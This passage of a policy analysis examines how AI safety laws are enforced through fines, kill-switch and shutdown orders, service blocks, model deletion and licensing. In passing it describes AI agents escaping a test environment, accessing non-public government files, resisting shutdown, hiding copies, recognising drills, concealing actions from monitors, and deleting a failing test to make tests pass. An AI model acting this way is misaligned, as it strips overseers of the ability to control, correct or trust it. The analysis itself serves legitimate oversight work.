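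As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company, but was preparing to open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would test the research exemption. If the Commission proceeds against only these two companies, it should be ready for Bank Mellat's argument about being singled out, since Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

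How the Commission learns of incidents matters as much as what it can do about them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) records that OpenAI also told the AI Office, and concludes that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. If this is right, the office will often depend on voluntary disclosure or on the whistleblower channel it has opened.

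It has little capacity of its own to look for breaches. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is about one person for each provider that received a request in the first round.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states have chosen lighter duties and much smaller fines. California's SB 53, the first of these state laws, has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes its approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while letting the state check their claims. Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.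 The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. A developer that promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities can be fined if it skips a test, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can much more easily argue that it complied. Ziosi and her co-authors therefore treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California faces in applying the law.

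New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Tripling the maximum penalty is a small step up the enforcement pyramid, although $3 million is still trivial for a company above the revenue threshold.

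Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find a skipped test that a regulator relying on incident reports would never hear about. If auditors are competent and independent, audits may improve compliance more than a larger fine would.

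The reporting deadlines and frameworks give these states information, which was SB 53's main purpose, but nothing like Article 93's power of recall. In California, a power to shut down models is still only a proposal.

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia may go further than the American states. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files in a government health statistics portal, though a government review found that it had obtained no personal details. On 10 November the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise frontier developers that want to operate in the country (EconoTimes, *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access*, 2026).

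The regulator would enforce six duties. Developers would have to maintain safeguards, assess serious risks, allow independent evaluations, notify the government quickly of incidents, publish safety and security frameworks, and comply with updated standards. The duty to maintain safeguards would apply both while companies build models and when they deploy them. This wording seems to cover training, which would avoid the EU's difficulty with models that have not reached the market. However, the duty would be hard to enforce during training, since most training happens abroad.

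The government has not announced how large the penalties would be. It has accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance, or a "failure to prevent" offence, though neither is law yet. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, a company can be guilty because it did not stop a specified harm.

### When a fine deters

How large would Australia's penalties need to be? The deterrence condition behind the enforcement pyramid, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), gives a way to work this out. If *p* now stands for the whole chance of being fined, from detection to penalty, a fine *F* deters a breach when

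*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *G* is the company's gain from the breach.

A frontier developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or $1.5 billion, in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. The table shows the gain above which breaking the rule is profitable, assuming the regulator always imposes the maximum fine.

| Chance of being fined | EU maximum of $1.5 billion | Maximum of $1 million |
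|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $1 million |
| 50% | $750 million | $500,000 |
| 10% | $150 million | $100,000 |
| 1% | $15 million | $10,000 |

Suppose the developer can release a model a month before its main rival by skipping a safety evaluation that the law requires. If a fine is certain, the EU maximum is worth paying only when the month's lead brings in more than $1.5 billion in profit, about 36 percent of an average month's revenue. If the chance of a fine is one in ten, the lead only has to bring in more than $150 million, which is less than 4 percent of a month's revenue. The $1 million fine, even if it is certain, is worth paying for any lead that earns more than $1 million, an amount that a company of this size takes in as revenue every ten or eleven minutes.

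The value of a month's lead is hard to estimate, but even on a modest guess the two fines differ in how well they would deter a breach. Suppose the lead raised the developer's sales over the following year by 1 percent, or $500 million, and $200 million of this was profit. The EU maximum would then deter the breach if the chance of a fine was above 13 percent, which seems achievable for a skipped evaluation that auditors or employees would know about. A $1 million cap would deter it only if the state could prove more than 200 separate violations.

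These figures somewhat overstate the deterrent effect of the EU fine. The Commission has to set a proportionate amount, and for a first offence it might choose $300 million. With a one-in-ten chance of a fine, a breach would then be profitable if it gained the developer more than $30 million. Delay weakens the fine further. If the developer can earn 10 percent a year on its money and pays the $1.5 billion four years later, the fine is worth about $1 billion at the time of the breach. But a growing company may face a higher maximum by then, if the Commission bases it on turnover in the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases.

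The calculation also explains why a corrective order can deter more than a fine. If the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing its models there for two months would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine. Customers might also move to a rival and stay there. Managers who would not worry much about a $1.5 billion fine might therefore work quite hard to avoid a withdrawal.

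### Objections to fines

The most common complaint about fines is that rich companies treat them as a cost of doing business. This is plainly true of the million-dollar caps if the fine is the only consequence, because a developer gains more from almost any useful shortcut than it could lose. The EU maximum is harder to ignore, but even $1.5 billion may look affordable to managers who believe that the first company to build a much more capable model will dominate the industry.

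Defenders of fines can reply that paying a fine does not entitle a provider to continue the breach. The Commission can still ask it to comply, restrict the model and impose another fine if it refuses. This is a good answer when the breach is continuing, such as missing documentation or weak security, but it is less convincing when the breach ended before the regulator acted. A developer that skipped an evaluation to release its model a month early has already benefited, and an order to run the evaluation now will not take that benefit away.

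Legislators could instead tie the fine to the gain, so that a company forfeits whatever it earned from the breach and pays a penalty on top. The fine would then rise with the incentive to break the rules, but someone would have to estimate what a month's lead was worth, and the company's economists would surely give a low estimate. Daily penalties that accumulate until a company complies are simpler. The AI Act mentions "periodic penalty payments" in passing, but Article 101 authorises only fines up to a fixed maximum.

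Raising the probability of a fine is often better than raising its size. Going from a 10 percent to a 30 percent chance triples the expected cost to a company that breaks the rules, just as tripling the fine would. Unlike a larger fine, though, a higher probability costs compliant companies nothing extra and doesn't require a court to decide whether a very large penalty suits the offence. It does cost the public money, but the EU could employ several times as many evaluators for a small fraction of one maximum fine.

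The opposite objection is that fines without a cap would ruin small companies and leave the market to large ones. A percentage of revenue mostly avoids this, but Article 101's fixed amount does not. A startup with 10 million euros in turnover could in theory face a fine of 15 million, or 150 percent of its revenue. Under the Act's general penalty rules, small firms and startups face the lower of the two limits, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains. For the same startup, 3 percent would be 300,000 euros. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers, so a small provider depends on the Commission and the court to keep its fine proportionate.

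The American laws protect small developers by exempting them. Because the threshold is $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine for a single violation cannot exceed 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company with billions from investors and no sales could train a frontier model without meeting the threshold. Even the EU could fine such a company at most 15 million euros, much less than the cost of a large training run.

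A higher cap would increase deterrence only up to the value of everything such a company owns, because it cannot pay more than that and its shareholders are not normally liable for the rest. A nearly insolvent startup might therefore gamble on a dangerous release that a profitable company would avoid. For such a startup, a regulator would have to rely on measures that do not depend on ability to pay, such as keeping its model off the market.

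## Orders to halt training or shut down a model

An order to halt training or shut down a model addresses the danger directly, whether or not the company could pay a fine. In the second half of 2026, California's government, three groups of members of Congress and a committee of the British Parliament proposed allowing such orders. None of these proposals had become law by early December. The closest power in force is the European Commission's ability to have a model withdrawn under Article 93, but this probably does not cover a model still in training.

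### What it takes to stop a model

Pausing a training run is technically easy. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a set of files with the current weights and everything else needed to resume. Developers rely on checkpoints because hardware often fails. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that one of its runs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and the company still finished the model.

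A pause therefore destroys little work, and most of its cost comes from delay and idle chips. If a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a 30-day pause wastes $144 million of chip time. The waste is much smaller if the developer can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. But the developer could also use them to start a slightly different run the next day, so the regulator has to define what it is forbidding. An order that covers any further training of the model, or any new run above a stated amount of computation, is harder to evade than one against "the current run".

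The order also has to cover the checkpoint, because staff can run the partly trained model from it and a thief can copy it. For a model with a trillion weights, a full checkpoint might take up about 14 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

Cutting off internal use is harder to verify. A model acts only while servers run it, a process called inference, so stopping inference stops every agent on those servers. But programs the agents wrote earlier keep running, and any passwords they collected still work. If an agent has copied the model's weights to a machine outside the company, the shutdown does not affect that copy. Staff would have to search for these programs, passwords and copies afterward, possibly without the AI tools they normally use for security work.

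To withdraw public access, the developer closes its apps and its programming interface, and any cloud companies that sell the model have to cut it off too. A business customer such as a bank may lose a lot if it has built software around the model, tested it for months and paid for a custom version. Moving to an older or rival model might take a morning for a simple application, but far longer for one that needs retesting. A sudden stop can also leave work half done, for instance if an agent was moving a company's records between databases. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, advises companies to write down what would break if they had to disable a model, and to rehearse disabling it.

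None of these steps can recall weights that a developer has already published. A regulator can make the developer take down the download page, and perhaps make large hosting sites do the same, but anyone who has a copy can keep running it and pass it on. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that models with published weights, known as open-weight models, are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. To be useful, an order must therefore come before the weights are published. It must also come before they are stolen, since a shutdown order would bind the developer and not the thief.

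### California's report

The most detailed design for a shutdown power comes from California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models that an outside organisation would continually check. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

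Newsom had rejected a similar requirement two years earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 (Fisher Phillips, a law firm, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, 2025). The California Legislature's bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. A full shutdown covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies it no longer controlled. The bill also called for risk assessments and third-party audits, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly.

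Under the 2026 report, the state could order the shutdown itself, which goes further than SB 1047. The state would need a credible reason to believe that a catastrophic threat was imminent, and the company would have to be unable or unwilling to act. The second condition builds part of the necessity test into the power. If a developer is already shutting its model down, an order adds nothing, and a court would ask why the state had issued one. The condition also gives managers a reason to act first, since they can then choose how to stop and what to tell customers.

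The difficult case is a developer that promises to act but moves slowly. Suppose its engineers want 12 hours to move hospitals onto an older model, and state officials think the danger could spread within two hours. Both sides might be acting in good faith. The state would probably have to argue that a company unable to act in time counts as unable to act.

"Imminent" also sets a high bar. An agent attacking a power grid today meets it, but a training run that might produce a dangerous model in three months hardly does. The trigger therefore seems better suited to stopping models that are already running than to halting training as a precaution, though an early checkpoint that misbehaves could still meet it.

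An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it. This raises questions about fair procedure, because the developer would have to comply before the court ruled on its objections. But an emergency power would be of little use without this rule, since a lawsuit can easily outlast an emergency.

An order is also useless if the company can't carry it out. The report recommends that developers prepare a containment protocol with several layers, in case one fails. A developer might, for example, first revoke an agent's permissions, then stop inference, then disconnect the servers from the network or cut their power. The layers would matter most with a model that resists being switched off. They would also help keep orders proportionate, because a regulator that can have one agent's permissions revoked may not need to shut down a service with millions of users.

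An outside body would verify that the protocol works. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement of the report, California has just passed two laws that could support such checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The checks could not begin soon, because the executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and the state must then receive and judge applications.

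To check that a model can be shut down, a verifier could give it the task of surviving shutdown inside a sealed environment, then measure how much of its activity continued. This would be a better test than a drill in which engineers switch off a cooperative model. Such a drill would show that the cables and permissions are in order, but it would reveal little about an agent that hides copies of its work or has learned to recognise drills. Giving a model the task of surviving shutdown is itself somewhat dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

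### The power to cap automated AI research

The California report also proposes a standby power over recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The state could cap the development and use of such systems, and developers would have to be more open about how far they have automated their own research.

This is less restrictive than ControlAI's plan, which would prohibit AI that improves AI. The state can set a high cap at first and lower it as evidence of danger grows, and until it imposes one, developers lose only some secrecy. A cap would also address a gap in the shutdown power, which is limited to "imminent" threats, since rapid self-improvement could create a serious threat well before anyone could call it imminent.

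The difficulty is deciding what to count. The same model might fix an ordinary bug and design a training method on the same day, and a cap on AI-written lines of code would catch both. A cap on computing power looks more practical. A state could, for instance, let a developer use no more than a tenth of its research chips for experiments that no human had reviewed. Managers might respond by having an engineer approve hundreds of experiments at a glance, so the rule would need to define a real review.

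A California cap would also apply only within the state, or at least could be challenged in court if it reached further. Many of the companies are in California, but much of their computing equipment is elsewhere. The state can regulate decisions that managers make in San Francisco, but those managers can move. This is probably the best argument for giving the power to the federal government, although Congress has so far been slower than California.

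Newsom leaves office in January 2027. According to the Bureau of AI, the governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature to implement the recommendations.

### The triggers in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed similar powers with rather different triggers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. That was a few days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident, as Politico reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

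- interference by anyone or anything with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

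*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, because it requires an incident before the Secretary can act. The Secretary could not act against a model that has shown in tests that it could design a pathogen but has not caused an incident. Still, only one of the four qualifying events requires deaths or damage, so the Secretary could act well before a disaster if a model tampered with its monitoring software.

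In other ways the trigger is very broad. Agents often pursue unintended goals, usually harmlessly. A coding agent that deletes a failing test because it was told to make the tests pass arguably meets the definition. To prevent overreaction, the bill relies on a separate clause requiring the ordered action to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A shutdown over the deleted test would fail that standard, but the company would have to comply first and show this afterward.

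The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Unlike ControlAI's prohibition on escape, this exclusion protects developers that test honestly. But it might also cover the Hugging Face attack, the best-known incident of the year. The government would answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could reply that the exercise was still structured testing, which the bill doesn't define. Lawmakers could settle the point by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

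Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which has a forward-looking trigger, on 19 November. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This is close to California's test, but a serious danger need not be catastrophic, and Jacobs does not mention any requirement that the company has failed to act.

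Anthropic would set a higher, numerical threshold for government action. In October the company reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) called the proposal autocratic and objected to technology firms deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

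That objection is a little unfair, since safety regulators in many fields set thresholds of this kind and the Kill Switch Act has one too. A more practical problem is that officials would have to forecast the number of deaths, and nobody can show in advance that a misbehaving agent threatens 50 people and not 30. A company that wanted to resist an order would find an expert to support the lower figure. The threshold would be more useful as a guide to the scale of harm Congress had in mind than as a rule for judges to enforce.

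The Bureau of AI argues that neither "emergency" in California's recommendations nor "serious and immediate danger" in the federal outline specifies what evidence would be enough. A statute could address this by keeping a general test of imminent danger and listing events that normally satisfy it, such as sabotage of a shutdown or an unauthorised copy of the weights. Officials would then have some clear criteria to rely on when they had to decide quickly, and a company would know which events to report.

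### Which companies and activities the orders would reach

The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an interface or hosted service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As with the state laws, a well-funded startup with no sales would not be covered, nor would a company that kept its most capable model entirely for internal use. The Secretary could change these definitions every year by regulation, which might bring such companies under the Act but might also lead to a court case over how far the Secretary can depart from what Congress wrote.

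A company would have to be able to stop inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The list does not include pausing a training run. The drafters were clearly thinking of models in use, though a government lawyer could argue that shutting a system down includes stopping its training.

Another House bill is clearer on this. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders about a model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office. An order could therefore reach a company only a week into its first training run of that size.

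The ten gaps the British committee found in UK law include the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment, and weak controls on training, internal use and containment. The committee wants a regulator that can pause or ban models. Like Australia's planned regulator, this regulator could do little about training abroad, so its power over training would matter mainly for developers with laboratories in the UK, or as an example for other countries.

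### Who gives the order and how long it lasts

The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department would decide under the FRONTIER Act. According to Tom's Hardware, it would also decide under Anthropic's draft, which would let no other agency stop a model. Jacobs and her colleagues do not name a decision-maker in their announcement. In Britain, the committee thinks that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. The government has not promised anything, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

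The American bills differ most on duration. An order under the Kill Switch Act would have no end date. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

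A week could pass before the company received even an administrative answer. A developer earning $50 billion a year from the model would lose nearly $1 billion in sales in that time. Such an order may well be justified if the model is sabotaging its own shutdown, but it would be hard to justify in the third month, after the developer had fixed the fault. Even then, the bill would not require the Secretary to review the order.

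The FRONTIER Act as introduced deals with this better. A provisional emergency order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the company would get a hearing and could go to court. A time limit is useful because it requires officials to show that the danger remains, rather than leaving the company to show that it has passed. An order could expire before investigators finish, so a good statute would allow renewal on fresh evidence.

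The Kill Switch Act has some sensible provisions that the other proposals could borrow. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records so investigators could find out what went wrong. It would also have to warn users. The Secretary would have to verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. When setting the technical requirements, officials would have to consider graduated responses, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability, moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version, and suspending the system. They would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

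The daily fine for disobeying an emergency order is a weak deterrent for a large developer. It could be $20 million, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. Managers who thought only about money might prefer to pay the fine and keep the model running. The courts would be a stronger deterrent, because the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that defied a court order would be in contempt.

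A clause on technical defects is more worrying. If a defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of finding it, the bill treats the violation as if it had never happened. That is reasonable for a late report caused by a software error, but a developer could also claim the 30 days to repair a shutdown switch that failed in an emergency. The verification that California proposes would be more useful here than any penalty, because it would find the broken switch before anyone needed it.

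The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act will both lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

### Blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Governments have already used laws written for other purposes to stop people from using AI systems. In the first major case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets authorities ban data processing temporarily or permanently. The Garante argued that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

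The block lasted four weeks. In April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make, and the company added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It restored the service in Italy on 28 April. The model kept running for users outside Italy throughout.

The case also offers a rare measure of what users lose. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for tools to evade the block rose, which may explain part of the recovery. The losses would probably be larger now, because ChatGPT was then only four months old and few companies had built on it. A shutdown at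 the source would also be far harder to evade than a block in one country, because users would have nothing to connect to.

The legal dispute lasted much longer than the block. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros over the same service, and OpenAI appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the original order. The ruling did not restore the time lost to the block, and other developers that comply first and sue later can face the same outcome even if they win.

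The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January, it asked what personal data the company collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante again used the GDPR, ordering DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately and with no end date. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

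But DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model, R1, ten days before the order. Anyone in Italy could still download them or use a copy hosted by another company. The order served its purpose of protecting Italians from sending their data to DeepSeek, so it could be proportionate even though the model remained available. If the Garante had been worried about what R1 could do, the same order would have been nearly useless and might have failed the suitability test.

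In January 2026 three Asian governments blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January, under a 2020 regulation on online services. Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had already sent two notices to Musk's companies and considered their answers inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked the chatbot within the week, citing the danger to children.

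On 14 January the social network X, where Grok operates, announced that it would stop the chatbot from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and the Philippines did so at about the same time. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its commitments. The blocks probably contributed to X's decision, but British and Californian authorities had also opened investigations that week, so it is hard to know how much.

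Malaysia's conduct resembles the enforcement pyramid, but blocking the whole chatbot is harder to defend as necessary. The governments objected only to image editing, and people also used the chatbot for translation and homework. They had a fair excuse, because a government can make internet providers block a website, but only the developer can disable a feature. A regulator with direct authority over the developer would not have that excuse, and should normally order it to disable the feature before shutting down the whole chatbot.

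### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models, which goes further than a block. It relied on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, sometimes together with a children's privacy law. The idea is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use.

Everalbum, a photo storage company, told some users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement the FTC finalized in May 2021, the company had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had built with users' data. In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its weight-loss app collected from children without their parents' consent.

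The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled with the FTC in December 2023. Its shops had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and staff had followed or accused innocent customers after false matches. The FTC banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

All three companies settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC's general power extends to destroying a model over a company's objection. The models were also small and cheap to replace. Deleting a frontier model would be a far more severe penalty. Suppose a developer had spent $500 million on training, and a thousandth of the training data came from children whose parents had not consented. Deletion would remove the benefit of the unlawful data and everything the developer had gained lawfully from the rest. A European court would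 ask whether the developer could instead retrain the model to remove what it had learned from the children's data. Methods for doing this are still unreliable, which is the regulator's best argument for deletion.

Deletion is also a poor response to an emergency. It destroys evidence investigators would need and, unlike a pause, cannot be reversed if the alarm turns out to be false. It makes more sense after an investigation has shown that the model is dangerous and that further training will not make it safe. Even then, the regulator would have to find every checkpoint and backup.

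## Licences and their revocation

Officials who want to halt a training run with an emergency order have to learn of a danger and then show that the legal conditions for the order are met. Licensing shifts this work to the developer, which may not train a large model until it has satisfied the regulator. When the evidence is unclear, officials can therefore refuse to license a run that they usually couldn't stop with an emergency order. The evidence will often be unclear in frontier AI, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

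A licence also makes it simpler to stop a company later. Because unlicensed training is already illegal, the regulator can revoke the licence without imposing a new prohibition.

Some conditional bans stop short of licensing. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without meeting certain duties to the government, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Under that clause, the developer judges for itself whether it has complied and officials have to catch it if it is wrong, whereas a developer that needs a licence has to wait for officials to decide.

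Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how licensing could grow out of milder rules. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, perhaps as safety cases like those for nuclear power plants. Eventually they would need approval before starting a run, as companies already do for rocket launches and scientists for some dangerous biological experiments. They could also need a second approval, based on independent tests, before releasing a model. Belfield thinks the risk assessment would add little burden, since companies already assess risks when they plan a run. That is probably true of the paperwork, but waiting for approval could be expensive. If 100,000 chips stand idle, as in the earlier example of a paused run, each day of delay costs the developer nearly $5 million.

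### ControlAI's three licences

The licence scheme that ControlAI sketches in its brief for governments has three tiers.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10²⁵ operations | Detailed plans for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system whose risk is unacceptable |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second | Tracking of hardware and identity checks on customers |
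| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Continued compliance with safety rules after any changes to the model |

The plans for a training licence must match the voluntary commitments that leading companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The licence would therefore make those commitments conditions for doing business.

The compute threshold is low. A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a data centre with a little over 100 of them would need a licence. At full speed, that data centre would take about three years to complete 10²⁵ operations. A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop developers from spreading an unlicensed run across many small sites, but it would also cover universities and mid-sized companies that have no plans to train a frontier model.

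An application would be approved automatically if it did not significantly increase the model's capabilities, so the regulator would not have to review every customer-service chatbot. But someone would still have to decide what counts as a significant increase, and giving an ordinary model better tools can make it much more capable.

ControlAI gives only one ground for revoking a licence: a breach of its four prohibitions, such as the ban on AI that improves AI. A developer that ignored its own risk plan, or a cloud company that never checked its customers, would apparently keep its licence. A British version of ControlAI's brief, which would make the AI Security Institute the regulator, omits revocation. A working statute would have to fill this gap, since licence conditions have little effect if the regulator cannot act on breaches.

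### The permit process in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill, H.R. 10538 in the House, would start with a pause and later require permits. The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

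The department's rules would have to require even chartered developers to submit a plan before they began work on a model and to get final approval before they released it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The head of the department would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology developed (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

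The rule for ending the pause is weak because a hostile Congress could keep the pause in place for years by refusing to fund the department, even if the department's rules were ready. A developer could then argue that a temporary measure had become a permanent ban without anyone having to justify one. A fixed end date, which Congress could extend, would be easier to defend.

It is also unclear what the department could approve. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill separately forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design biological weapons. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that models can already automate research to build smarter AI. By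 their own description, then, the bill would outlaw models now in use.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its reading seems right. Most models above the 10²⁵ threshold can speed up research to some extent, and many can deceive people. The department could approve few of these models unless developers could remove these traits. Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but a model that could no longer help with AI research would probably also be much worse at programming. Congress could fix this by letting the department license models with precursor traits under strict conditions and reserving the outright ban for superintelligence.

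Some of the people who would work under these permits support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But Casar may try a narrower bill first. In November he said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

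### The voluntary federal framework

The Trump administration has officially rejected licensing. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A developer may ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and help choose the "trusted partners" who can use the model early. Section 3(c) states that none of this creates a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

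In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy argues that the framework was unlikely from the start to stay voluntary. Because the test is secret, a developer must take part to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps decide who gets early access, so a developer that stays out may lose business.

Events soon after the order support Reddy's argument. In mid-June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both because it had no reliable way to do so, and the government later let a small group of approved cyber defenders use Mythos again. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had approved. The directive to Anthropic looks more like an export control than a use of the voluntary framework, but a company that has had to withdraw two models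 will feel pressure to accept the next invitation under that framework.

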